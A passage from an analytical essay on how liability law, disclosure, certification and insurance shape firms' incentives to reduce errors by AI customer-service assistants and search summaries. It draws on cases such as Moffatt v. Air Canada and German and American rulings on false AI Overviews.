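| What the firm pays | Error cost per contact, unchecked | Error cost plus reviewer | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150 for one noticed error in ten | $0.83 | $1.17 | Deploys unchecked |
| $500 for one noticed error in ten | $1.35 | $1.27 | Deploys with reviewer |
| $150 for every noticed error | $2.85 | $1.57 | Deploys with reviewer |
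| $500 for every noticed error | $8.10 | $2.62 | Deploys with reviewer |

If the firm couldn't find a reviewer, it would give up the assistant only in the last row. That row assumes that everyone who notices an error gets paid. If nine in ten still get nothing, the award would have to be $5,000 to have the same effect.

The multiplier also applies to false refusals. When a bot wrongly denies a $150 refund, under ordinary damages the firm pays only what it already owed. If *d* is 0.3, it keeps the money seven times in ten. An award of $500 raises the expected payment to 0.3 × $500 = $150, which cancels the gain.

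Courts would struggle to apply the rule, because nobody has measured *d* for a support bot, and it differs greatly between kinds of error. Large awards would also change *d*. If the prospect of $500 led customers to look harder and notice 60 percent of errors, the firm's cost would rise to $16.20 a contact, more than twice the harm. In many countries, courts can award only what the victim lost. American law has something like a multiplier for unwanted automated phone calls, since the recipient can claim $500 a call, far more than the damage a single call does.

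### When full compensation is too much

Suppose each error does $80 of harm, customers notice every error, and nobody can check the answers in time. The expected harm is $4 a contact and the assistant saves $5, so society gains from deployment. But a firm that pays full compensation and also loses customers expects to lose 0.05 × ($40 + $80) = $6 a contact, so it won't deploy the assistant.

Liability deters too much here because the firm pays damages on top of losing $40 of business. That lost business is mostly a competitor's gain, not a loss to society. Damages of $40 would cut the firm's cost to $4 and let the deployment go ahead, but each customer would recover only half of her loss.

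Polinsky and Shavell (2010) made a broader case against liability in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*. They argued that reputation and regulation already restrain the makers of many widely sold products, so lawsuits prevent few accidents, while the legal costs are about as large as the compensation victims receive. John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* that this argument underestimates how many accidents lawsuits prevent. They also argued that liability exists to give injured people recourse against whoever wronged them, regardless of its effect on incentives.

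On incentives, the two sides are partly describing different products. In the $80 example, customers see every error, and lost business already costs the firm half as much as the harm. This is close to the situation Polinsky and Shavell have in mind. In the original example, lost business costs the firm 60 cents against $7.50 of harm, so liability would duplicate little existing incentive to prevent harm.

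Their point about legal costs depends on whether the firm can reduce errors. Suppose it compensates every noticed error in the original example, and each dollar of compensation takes another dollar in legal costs, split evenly between the two sides. Without a reviewer, compensation and legal costs each come to $2.25 a contact. The firm's total cost is about $3.98, so it still deploys, and the legal costs prevent no errors. With a reviewer available, $1 of checking and 45 cents of legal costs prevent $6 of harm.

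The argument about recourse doesn't depend on these calculations. A customer who loses $80 because she trusted the firm's assistant has a claim to $80, even if $40 would give the firm better incentives. Accepting this means accepting that some useful assistants will stay off the market.

### Moffatt against Air Canada

Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim the discount within 90 days, but the airline had no such policy and refused to pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay him C$812.02.

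PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* describes Air Canada's defence, which tribunal member Christopher Rivers summarised as a claim that its chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". Rivers called this "a remarkable submission". Air Canada also pointed out that the chatbot had linked to a page with the correct rule, but Rivers saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another.

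The C$812.02 award, about US$570 by PYMNTS's conversion, consisted of C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees. A firm that saves $5 a contact recovers the full award in 114 contacts, so a single award of this size gives it no reason to change anything. Moffatt was also unusually well placed to win. The error was a promise of money, so he discovered it when he tried to collect. He had a screenshot, and the tribunal handles small claims without requiring a lawyer.

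The case may matter more for what other customers and firms' lawyers learn from it. If news of it led firms to compensate 30 percent of noticed errors instead of 10 percent, the firm in the worked example would hire its reviewer. But this tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, and a customer who has never heard of Moffatt may still take the first refusal as final.

### Two publishers in Munich

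Moffatt was a customer, but AI systems can also harm third parties. In January 2026, someone searched Google for a German publishing house's name and the German word for "scam", a combination that Google's autocomplete had suggested. The AI Overview began with "Yes" and described subscription traps, surprise bills and frequent name changes. It had confused the publisher and one of its subsidiaries with unrelated companies. The first source it cited was a law firm's warning that mentioned neither the publisher nor the subsidiary.

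Munich's regional court, LG München I (2026), ruled mostly for the two publishers on 28 May in case 26 O 869/26. German courts have long held search engines responsible for what other people's pages contain only after someone reports an obvious violation. The Munich judges refused to extend this protection to AI Overviews, for three reasons:

- The overview put the results in its own words and its own order, with a direct answer at the top and advice at the end.
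- It made claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. The judges gave this reason the most weight.
- The publishers would otherwise have had nobody to sue. The owners of the linked pages had never made the false claims, and Google would have had to remove only obvious violations.

Google argued that users know they shouldn't trust AI blindly and can check the links. The judges replied that a chance to disprove a statement doesn't normally free the speaker from liability. German press law already protects people from false headlines, even if the article inside the paper corrects them, because many readers see only the front page. The judges added that the overview would be much less useful if users had to check every link. The browsing data support them, since people hardly ever open the sources an overview cites.

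The judges also thought Google could have caught the error by comparing the overview with its sources. Google hadn't done so even after the publishers complained. When their lawyers emailed, Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address, and a similar overview appeared eight days later.

Because the publishers had complained, the judges left open whether Google has a duty to check for false statements before anyone complains. If liability begins only with a complaint, Google pays nothing for false statements until then, however many it publishes, so it has a reason to remove errors but not to prevent them.

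The remedy has a similar limit. The publishers asked for an injunction rather than damages, so Google must pay most of the legal costs but nothing for the original harm. But it faces a fine of up to €250,000 each time it repeats one of the banned claims, and the injunction is hard to comply with because its software writes every overview afresh. Google said the text had disappeared as its system learned, but the judges found that a repetition couldn't be reliably ruled out.

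The publishers lost part of their case because they couldn't prove that a claim about working with a debt collector was false. The burden of proof stayed with them because the judges thought the claim too mild to shift it to Google, as PPC Land explains. The ruling is preliminary, and Foo (2026) reported on 12 June, in *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*, that Google would appeal on the grounds that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors" and not how overviews work in general.

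### A different answer in Berlin

Four days after the Munich judgment, Berlin's regional court described AI summaries as merely a new format for search results (LG Berlin II, 2026). A perfume company had sued because searches for "scent twins" produced summaries that named its brands next to cheap imitations. The judges found that an average user understands that the AI is summarising other people's pages. In their view, the search engine's operator neither presents the text as its own nor decisively influences its content.

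The two courts disagree about whose words a summary contains. The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format* finds the Berlin view shaky, because the operator chooses the model and decides how the answers are structured and displayed. That criticism seems right, since Google changed the model between Oumi's two tests and this altered the share of correct answers, which would be odd if Google had no decisive influence on them.

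But the Berlin case was about trademark law. The judges had to decide whether the operator had used the brand names in its own advertising, and nobody argued that it had invented anything. The summaries seem to have reported the linked pages fairly accurately. Munich's third reason hardly applies either, since the perfume company could try to sue the sellers who compared their products with its brands. A court could follow both rulings by making the operator liable for what its assistant adds, such as fabrications, but not for what the assistant accurately repeats, even when the source is wrong.

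Other German courts have mostly leaned towards the Munich court's position. In 2025 a Frankfurt court accepted that a false overview could be unlawful, but the surgeon who sued lost because the overview was not false. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* describes two more decisions, one from Hamburg against a chatbot's fabrication and one from Hamm under unfair competition law. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to Germany's highest civil court, which could settle part of the disagreement.

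### American cases and victims who aren't customers

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, noticed late in 2024 that customers were cancelling contracts. According to the complaint described in PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*, the customers had read on Google that the state's attorney general had sued the company over deceptive sales practices. No such lawsuit existed. The company put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million.

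These customers left Wolf River but not Google. Most of them presumably never learned that the claim was false, so they had no reason to distrust Google. Wolf River could punish Google only by no longer using it, which would cost Google a trivial amount of advertising income. When a victim has so little business to withdraw, *qM* is close to zero, and liability is almost the only way to make Google bear any of the loss.

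Harm is hard to detect here too. Wolf River found out because customers who had already signed had to explain why they were cancelling. The company can't count the people who read the overview and never called, or prove that it lost their business.

A defamation case can also take years to reach the question of liability. Google tried to move Wolf River's lawsuit to federal court, but in January 2026, ten months after Wolf River sued, a judge ruled that Google had asked too late and sent the case back to state court (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026).

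Google has failed to get two other cases dismissed. In one, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), the activist Robby Starbuck alleges that Google's former chatbot Bard falsely accused him of sexual assault, among other things. On 24 July, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court let the case continue. She called it "a new frontier for defamation law" but decided this stage on ordinary principles, as Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports. Starbuck had brought a similar case against Meta but later dropped it.

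James Keene, an author who describes himself as a former FBI operative, sued Google over AI Overviews that said he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women. A federal judge in Illinois let part of his case proceed in September 2026. In an amended complaint filed on 14 October, Keene alleges that he first complained in May 2025, that Google apologised privately, and that overviews still contained false claims about him 16 months later (Bot Mutiny, *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google*, 2026).

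None of these rulings decides whether Google is liable. The court treats Keene as a limited public figure, so he must also prove "actual malice", meaning that Google knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Google knows that some of its overviews are false, but it doesn't know which ones until somebody complains. If courts require knowledge of the particular statement, public figures will in effect have to report each falsehood, and Google will be liable only if it repeats the falsehood afterward.

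Google also argued in the Keene case that disclaimers keep ordinary users from taking an overview as fact, according to Law360's *Google* (2026). The judge didn't settle the point because the parties disagreed about whether Keene's overviews had carried one. If the argument succeeds, a firm could avoid liability by adding a warning, which is much cheaper than reducing errors. A warning also does little for those an overview describes, such as Wolf River, which lost its contracts because readers believed what they saw.

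Liability to third parties can also deter too much. Suppose an overview about whether a company is honest is worth $1 to the reader, earns Google 2 cents and does an average of 10 cents' harm to companies it wrongly accuses. Society gains 90 cents, but a fully liable Google would lose 8 cents and stop showing such overviews, including true warnings about real frauds. The loss to society would be less than the full 90 cents, because readers could still find those warnings through ordinary links. The Munich judges relied on this when they held that people can use the internet perfectly well without overviews.

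### The operator or the developer?

Google develops and operates its assistant, so it pays whether the developer or the operator is liable. It is harder to decide who should be liable when an airline buys its chatbot, or when a doctor asks a model about a patient. De Chiara and colleagues analyse the doctor's case. She asks an AI whether to choose a safe treatment or an operation that harms some patients. If it recommends the operation, she can pay to check the advice. The developer can spend money to make the AI more accurate, but she can't see how much it has spent.

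If the doctor is liable, she takes the patient's full loss into account, so she checks and operates only when doing so is worthwhile for society. But the developer has no reason to improve the AI, because it pays for none of the harm and can't charge more for accuracy the doctor can't see. If the developer is liable, it invests in accuracy, but the doctor then risks only her reputation and may follow the AI without checking.

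The table applies the model's formulas to its main example, treating the example's amounts as thousands of dollars. Operating is worth $4,000 to the doctor. Without advice, the operation would go wrong for 30 percent of patients, and each failure would cost the patient $20,000 and the doctor $4,000 in reputation. A check costs $200 and catches 80 percent of fabrications. The last column shows the average combined gain to the doctor and developer, after subtracting harm to patients and all costs.

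| AI's advice right before further investment | Who is liable | Does the doctor check? | Advice right after investment | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | Doctor | Yes | 75% | $1,120 |
| 75% | Developer | No | 82% | $990 |
| 90% | Doctor | Yes | 90% | $2,040 |
| 90% | Developer | No | 95% | $2,190 |

With the weaker AI, the doctor's checks prevent so much harm that it is better to make her liable. With the stronger AI, she has fewer errors to catch and the developer's investment is worth more than her checks, so it is better to make the developer liable. In this example, the better rule changes when the AI's advice is right about 83 percent of the time. A legislature that chooses the right rule today may therefore have to change it as models improve.

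De Chiara and colleagues also consider a compromise in which the doctor is liable unless she checks, in which case the developer is. This can preserve both incentives while models are middling, but the doctor checks too much, sometimes only to shift liability to the developer. A court must also establish whether she checked and perhaps what she found. Once the AI is so good that she no longer checks, the developer is never liable and stops investing.

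The two rules conflict only because the developer's spending is hidden. If the doctor could see how accurate the AI was, she would pay more for a better one, and making her liable would give both her and the developer the right incentives.

### Why a customer is not like the doctor

The doctor in the model chooses to use the AI, estimates its average accuracy correctly and can catch most of its fabrications for $200. A customer in a support chat didn't choose the assistant and usually can't check what it tells her about her own account. She also bears the harm from its errors herself, whereas in the model the patient bears it rather than the doctor.

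De Chiara and colleagues point out that a user who bears all the harm herself behaves as she would under operator liability, so a legal rule would add nothing. By that reasoning, Google's users already check their answers as much as they should. But the model assumes that users judge the risk correctly. Users who trust fluent answers too much, as people did in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, will check too little even when their own money is at stake.

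In customer service, the airline is in the doctor's position. It can hire a reviewer, send difficult questions to staff or switch the assistant off. It can also test rival chatbots before buying one, so it can judge a developer's accuracy much better than the doctor can. Both are reasons to make the airline liable, even when its chatbot is already good. The customer also knows which airline to sue, but probably not which developer. A small hotel that can't afford such tests is more like the doctor in the model, so the case for making the developer liable is stronger there.

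### What the new statutes cover

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive makes the opposite choice and places liability mainly on manufacturers, including software developers. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, and it applies to products that firms place on the market after 9 December 2026. A victim must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the technology makes a defect too hard to prove, a court can presume one.

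The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. Its recitals exclude purely financial loss, and only individuals can claim. It would not cover Moffatt's airfare, the contracts that Wolf River lost or the harm to the two Munich publishers' reputations. Almost every false answer about a refund or a bill would also fall outside it.

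A false answer about medicine could cause an injury that the directive does cover, but the victim may still lose because the recitals exclude information as such from the definition of a product. In 2021, under the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice ruled against a reader of an Austrian newspaper who injured her foot by following its health column. The column told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. The court held that the bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. Judges will have to decide whether a chatbot's false sentence is mere information, like the column, or a sign of defective software.

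A second European proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have gone further by making it easier to claim for a broad range of losses under national rules on fault, partly by letting courts presume that a firm's fault had caused its AI's output. The European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so people who lose only money because of a false answer still depend on each country's contract and tort law.

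California has dealt with a narrower problem. Since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rules out the defence that Air Canada tried in Moffatt's case. Defendants can still argue that the AI didn't cause the harm or that they couldn't have foreseen it. The law also gives people little more reason to bring small claims, such as one over a wrongly refused $150 refund.

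## Can disclosure, certification and insurance make accuracy visible?

A court can order a refund only after an assistant's error has harmed a customer. If she could see beforehand how often an assistant is wrong, she could avoid a bad one, and its operator would lose her business without a lawsuit. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, used the example of bad used cars, or "lemons", to work out what happens when buyers can't see quality.

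Suppose half of the assistants on sale are accurate, half are not, and customers can't tell them apart. An accurate one is worth $10 a month to a customer and costs $8 to run. An inaccurate one is worth $4 and costs $2. Customers will pay at most the average value, $7, so firms selling accurate assistants lose money and close. Customers then expect an inaccurate assistant and will pay at most $4. Each accurate assistant would have been worth $2 a month more than it cost, and that gain is lost. Akerlof counts such lost business as part of the cost of dishonesty, in addition to what cheated buyers lose.

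The accurate firms would survive if they ran more than two-thirds of the assistants, because customers would then pay over $8. But with many grades of quality, a market can vanish. In Akerlof's model, converted to dollars, cars are worth anything from nothing to $2,000 to their owners, and 50% more to buyers. At a price of $1,000, owners offer only cars they value at less than that. These are worth $500 on average to their owners and $750 to buyers, so nobody pays $1,000. The same happens at every other price.

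The market for assistants hasn't vanished, partly because customers can see some of the quality and partly because many of them pay nothing. Still, customers would pay an accurate firm in the first example $10 instead of $7 if it could prove its accuracy.

### Why accurate firms should publish, and often don't

Suppose five firms sell assistants that answer 95, 90, 85, 80 and 75 percent of questions correctly, and each firm can prove its score for free. If nobody publishes, customers expect 85 percent from all of them, so the best firm gains by publishing its 95. Customers then expect an average of 82.5 percent from the other four, which gives the 90 percent firm a reason to publish too. The next two firms publish for the same reason, and customers can work out that the remaining firm has the least accurate assistant.

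The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each made this argument, known as unravelling, in 1981. If it held in practice, firms would disclose their quality without a law requiring it. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the research, lists the assumptions behind the argument, and several fit AI assistants badly.

For one thing, proving accuracy costs money. Suppose it costs a firm as much as it would gain from looking four points more accurate. The three best firms still publish. If the 80 percent firm stays silent, customers expect 77.5 percent accuracy from it and the other silent firm. Publishing would gain it only 2.5 points, so it stays silent. A small hotel pays about as much as an airline to have 1,000 chatbot answers marked, but it spreads the cost over far fewer customers.

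Unravelling also requires customers to assume the worst of a silent firm. In the experiments in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), people revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many of the people they were dealing with weren't suspicious enough of silence. If customers in the example kept expecting 85 percent from every silent firm, the two worst firms would lose nothing by staying silent.

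Evidence from outside the laboratory comes from Maricopa County, Arizona, which from 2011 let each restaurant decide, just before an inspection, whether to have its letter grade posted online. *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) reports that only 58 percent of inspections led to a posted grade, although posting was free. Of the restaurants that declined, 49 percent would have earned an A. Among the A restaurants, those with better past inspections and customer reviews were less likely to post. Bederson and colleagues think the best restaurants withheld their grades to set themselves apart from those that seemed eager to show one. A company whose search engine people already trust may also see little to gain from publishing an error rate, so not publishing it needn't mean that the rate is bad.

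The biggest obstacle to making assistants' accuracy visible may be the lack of an agreed measure. In Oumi's second test, 91 percent of Google's overviews were correct, but only about 40 percent were both correct and fully supported. Google could truthfully advertise the first figure and a competitor the second. Customers learn very little from comparing one firm's share of correct answers with another firm's share of supported claims.

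Firms may also not know their own error rates, and a duty to disclose can give them a reason not to find out. Dranove and Jin cite theoretical work in which sellers who must publish every test result do less testing. They also explain that cigarette makers didn't advertise their brand as less harmful than others because doing so would have reminded smokers that all cigarettes are harmful. Similarly, a firm that advertises a 5 percent error rate may discourage people from using AI assistants in general, including its own.

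### Choosing among ten AI systems

*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people use accuracy information well when they have it. The researchers recruited 330 people for 30 short tasks, in which they judged whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan or whether a hotel review was fake. For each task, a participant could decide alone or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. Each right answer earned about 10 cents. Good systems were right 90 percent of the time and bad ones 15 percent. The researchers expected people deciding alone to be right about 55 percent of the time.

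Three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad, depending on the participant's group. Some groups saw only the systems' names, while others saw an accuracy label for each system. The labels helped but could mislead, because a third of the bad systems had high accuracy labels. Those bad systems represented ones that do well on a test but badly in real use because of poor training data. In the table below, the two middle columns follow from the experiment's design, and the last column shows what participants gained from the labels.

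| Bad systems out of ten | Chance of a right answer, system picked at random | Chance of a right answer, picked from those with high labels | Extra right answers per ten tasks with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 0.3 (possibly chance) |

The labels mattered most for the decision to delegate when six systems were bad, because a typical person then did better alone unless she could pick a system with a high label. Yet seeing labels didn't significantly change how often participants delegated. Participants who saw labels earned more because they chose better systems when they delegated. With nine bad systems, three of the four high labels belonged to bad ones, and people still delegated too much.

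Another group of 30 people faced nine bad systems and one good one, but could identify the good one with certainty because they saw the quality of each system's training data. They delegated only 57.7 percent of the tasks. Erlei and colleagues estimate that they earned about a fifth less than they would have by delegating every task, and suggest that they were overconfident, wanted to stay in control or still distrusted AI. The group was small, and the stakes were a few dollars.

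These results suggest that a label can help an accurate firm win customers from less accurate rivals but may not attract people who would rather not use an assistant at all. The experiment can't show whether labels lead firms to improve, because the systems' quality was fixed. Participants also learned after each task whether the answer was right, which users of real assistants often don't. A label also doesn't help someone who can't choose which assistant to use, such as a customer with a question about her phone bill.

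In the model by Zhang and colleagues, the effect of a certificate depends heavily on how many people understand it. Suppose an accurate assistant prevents $6 of harm per user, but its slowness costs each user $1 and it costs the firm $2 more per user to run. Users and the firm together gain $3 per user. If only 40 percent of users understand the certificate, the average user values the accuracy at $2.40. This is less than the $3 in combined costs, so the firm offering the accurate assistant ends up with less than half the market. It may then be unable to recover the fixed cost of building the better assistant, in which case it and its competitor both offer the inaccurate one.

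### What certifiers are paid to do

Akerlof pointed out that a merchant who can tell good cars from bad can profit from that skill. In the first example, a tester that customers trusted could charge an accurate firm up to $2 a month per customer, because the firm would close without the certificate. But the most profitable certificate isn't necessarily the most informative. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) shows that a monopoly certifier may earn the most by revealing only whether quality passes some minimum, and that it can still keep much of the gain from trade.

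Suppose five assistants are worth $2, $4, $6, $8 and $10 to a user, and customers assume that any assistant without a certificate is the $2 one. If the certifier publishes exact values for a flat fee, it earns at most $12 per user, for example by charging $4 to each of the best three. If it instead gives all five the same badge, customers value each assistant at the average, $6. Each firm will then pay up to $4 to avoid being taken for the $2 one, so the certifier earns $20 from a badge that gives customers no information.

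Real certifiers often reveal little too. *Coarse Grades* gives the example of Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical products and typically keeps the exact results confidential. America's voluntary Energy Star label shows only that an appliance met a standard, while the compulsory EnergyGuide label gives its energy use and expected cost.

Competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure, according to Lizzeri, but it also lets sellers shop around for the best result. If an assistant is right 90 percent of the time, a laboratory that tests it on 100 questions will typically report a score about three points too high or too low. A firm that pays three laboratories and publishes only the best score will report about 92.5 percent on average, which overstates the assistant's accuracy even though every laboratory was honest.

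Some certifiers relax their standards to win or keep customers. Dranove and Jin describe how corporate bond ratings became more favourable to the issuers, who pay for them, and less informative as the agency Fitch won business from its two larger competitors. American garages that test car emissions have passed failing cars to attract repeat business. Seals can also attract untrustworthy firms. A 2006 study found that websites with the TRUSTe privacy seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it, because the certifier checked little before issuing the seal.

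A strict and honest certifier faces a different problem, teaching to the test. When Chicago began holding schools accountable for low test scores, staff cheated more often, and researchers found serious cases in at least 4 to 5 percent of classrooms a year. After the US government began publishing some measures of nursing-home quality, the homes hardly improved on those measures and got worse on those it didn't publish. Hospitals in New York and Pennsylvania responded to published death rates for heart surgery partly by avoiding very sick patients.

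An operator could also lower its assistant's error rate by having it avoid hard questions. Suppose half of a chatbot's questions are easy and it gets 4 percent of them wrong, while it gets 20 percent of the hard ones wrong. Its overall error rate is 12 percent. If it stops answering hard questions, the rate falls to 4 percent, though its answers are no better. This helps customers if competent staff take the hard questions, but hurts them if nobody does. A certifier therefore has to count abandoned questions as well as wrong answers. Otherwise the score can mislead, as it did in the airline test that ignored a small model's empty replies.

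### Grades in restaurant windows

The best-known success of disclosure is in Los Angeles County. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens, and within two months the county had introduced hygiene grades for display in restaurant windows. Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores rose by about 5 percent. A restaurant's revenue hadn't depended on its hygiene score before the grades, but afterwards a restaurant with an A earned 5 percent more than it would have with a B. Hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20 percent compared with the rest of California.

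The fall in illness that persuaded many other places to adopt grades probably had another cause. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, extended the hospital data from five years to 26. They found that a very large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California a few years before the grades, so illness was already falling when grading began. The original method also showed a similar "effect" in nearby counties that hadn't changed their grading.

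Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their result in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, a reply with the same title as the paper it answers. They conceded that the decline was insignificant compared with the rest of Southern California, but suggested that the Los Angeles grades might have improved restaurants in neighbouring counties too. That is possible, but it would be hard to distinguish from the grades having no effect.

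The evidence that diners respond to grades still stands, because Ho and colleagues didn't re-examine the findings on inspection scores and revenue. The evidence that kitchens became cleaner is now weaker. Jin and Leslie had recognised that inspectors might have become more lenient once a bad grade could hurt a restaurant, and they used the hospital data to argue against this. Without those data, leniency could again plausibly explain some of the rise in scores.

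Other kinds of disclosure have had mixed results. In Massachusetts, large water suppliers that had to send customers reports on contaminants reduced violations by 30 to 44 percent. But when the US government published ratings of health plans for its retired employees, the ratings led only 0.7 percent of them to change plans. The information was worth about $160 a year to each person who switched and $1.11 to the average person. Search users are about as reluctant to switch, so a published error rate might well persuade few of them to do so. Dranove and Jin conclude that there is no consensus on whether the benefits of disclosure in health care and education outweigh the costs.

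Window grades also have advantages that a certificate for an AI assistant would lack. Public inspectors arrive unannounced, every restaurant faces the same test, and diners see the grade at the door, while they can still choose to eat elsewhere.

### Standards and audits in 2026

Developers publish fabrication scores for their models, but the error rate of an assistant built on a model also depends on the documents, instructions and checks that the operator adds. The best-known error rates for Google's overviews come from outsiders. T-Tech and Canada's tax agency have released figures for their own chatbots, but each chose the questions and decided what counted as an error.

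Existing standards mostly cover how a firm manages AI. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, requires an organisation to have procedures for assessing and controlling the risks of its AI systems. An auditor can certify that the procedures exist and that staff follow them, but the certificate doesn't show how often any assistant is wrong. The American standards agency NIST lists "confabulation", its word for fabrication, among the risks in its 2024 guidance on generative AI. The guidance suggests ways to test for confabulation, but it is voluntary.

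AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched in 2025, comes closer to certifying accuracy. It requires safeguards against fabricated answers and repeated testing by a third party. The repetition matters because an operator can replace the model behind an assistant overnight, and earlier results may then no longer apply. But a pass shows customers only that a firm met the requirements. If one certified assistant is wrong 2 percent of the time and another 8 percent, customers can't tell which is more accurate from the certification alone.

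The company behind AIUC-1 also arranges insurance for the agents it certifies. American fire insurers did something similar in 1894, when they set up the forerunner of Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical fittings for a fee. An insurer that passes a dangerous product has to pay for the fires, so it has more reason to be strict than a certifier that only collects fees.

### How a premium could price accuracy

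Insurance could make an assistant's accuracy visible to its operator through a yearly premium. In the worked example from the section on when deployment pays, the assistant makes five extra errors per hundred contacts, customers notice 30 percent of them, and the firm compensates a tenth of those at $150 each. With a million contacts a year, an insurer that took over these payments would expect to pay $225,000, or $112,500 if the assistant made half as many extra errors. An insurer that can measure the difference can offer the better assistant a much lower premium, so the operator can save money without having to convince customers that its answers are more accurate.

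But the insurer bases the premium on expected claims, and most harm never leads to a claim. The errors in the example cost customers $7.5 million a year, 33 times the expected payout. A reviewer who costs $1 a contact and catches 80 percent of errors would lower the premium by only 18 cents a contact, so the firm still wouldn't hire one. Reducing false refusals would hardly affect the premium either, since few customers discover them. Insurance can therefore pass on the incentives that liability creates, but it adds little where liability is weak.

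It can also weaken those incentives. Suppose a new law requires the firm to pay compensation for every noticed error. The table shows what an average error then costs the firm under different policies, and whether the reviewer is worth hiring.

| Insurance | Cost of an error to the firm | Reviewer saves the firm, per contact | Does it pay $1 for the reviewer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $57 | $2.28 | Yes |
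| Full cover at a fixed premium | $12 | $0.48 | No |
| Cover above the first $50 of each claim | $27 | $1.08 | Yes |
| Full cover at a premium that follows the error rate | $57 | $2.28 | Yes |

If insurance fully covers claims at a fixed premium, the firm loses only the business of customers who leave over errors, and it stops checking. This is moral hazard again, with the insurer in the customer's position. The insurer can restore the firm's incentive to check by making it pay part of each claim or by adjusting the premium as errors rise and fall. To adjust the premium, the insurer needs regular measurements of accuracy, and the firm may know about a decline before the insurer does.

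Business policies usually leave the firm to pay the first few thousand dollars of each claim. An award like Jake Moffatt's C$812.02 would then never reach the insurer. Insurance matters more for large claims, such as Wolf River's over its lost contracts.

A few insurers now sell cover of this kind. In May 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering policies through Lloyd's of London. According to PYMNTS, they cover court claims by customers or third parties harmed by an underperforming AI product. At the launch, Armilla's chief executive described cover that pays when a model does worse than it did in Armilla's assessment, such as when its accuracy drops from 95 to 85 percent. Such a policy rewards a firm for keeping its assistant as good as it was, but gives it less reason to reduce a steady error rate of 5 percent, because the assessment already included those errors.

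Other insurers have moved to exclude AI from their cover. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover, for use from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader "absolute" exclusion for several kinds of professional and management liability.

One reason for caution is that many assistants depend on the same few models. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1 percent chance a year of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, as car crashes mostly are, the insurer pays about $10 million a year and very rarely more than $20 million. If all the firms use one model that fails everywhere at once, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The average is the same, but a $1 billion loss could bankrupt the insurer. A short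 record of claims makes even the average hard to estimate.

Excluding an assistant's errors from general insurance policies may encourage accuracy. If a general policy covers those errors without mentioning them, the premium is the same however careless the operator is. Once the insurer excludes them, the operator must bear the losses itself or buy separate cover from an insurer that will ask how often the assistant is wrong.

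### Punishing false claims about accuracy

Published error rates help customers only if firms can't make them up. In September 2024 the attorney general of Texas announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose AI summarises patients' records for hospital staff. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The attorney general's office investigated and concluded that such figures were probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine, but it agreed that when it advertises an accuracy measure, it will explain what the measure means and how it is calculated.

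A rate that low is very hard to prove. About 300 faultless answers are enough to support a claim that the error rate is below 1 percent. By the same rule, a company would have to check about 300,000 summaries without finding one severe error to support this claim. A company can also lower its reported rate by calling fewer errors severe. The duty to explain the measure may therefore be more useful to hospitals than a fine would have been.

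The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a similar case in April 2025 against Workado, which had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 percent accurate. According to the FTC, the tool was right only 53 percent of the time on general text, little better than chance, because its developers had trained it mainly on academic writing. The order, which became final that August, bars Workado from claiming that its products are effective unless it has reliable evidence. A high score on one kind of material can mislead customers who use a product on another, much like the high labels on bad systems in the experiment by Erlei and colleagues.

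The FTC had already ordered DoNotPay, the self-described "robot lawyer", to pay $193,000 and notify past subscribers. In August 2025 it also sued Air AI, which sold conversational AI to small businesses, though mainly over promises about earnings and refunds.

These cases make it riskier to publish a false number, which makes accurate numbers more believable. But firms can still publish no number, and a lawyer who knows the cases may well recommend that. Investigators pursued Pieces and Workado over precise claims that could be checked. A company that said only that its answers "may include mistakes" would have given them nothing to test.

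## When is direct regulation needed?

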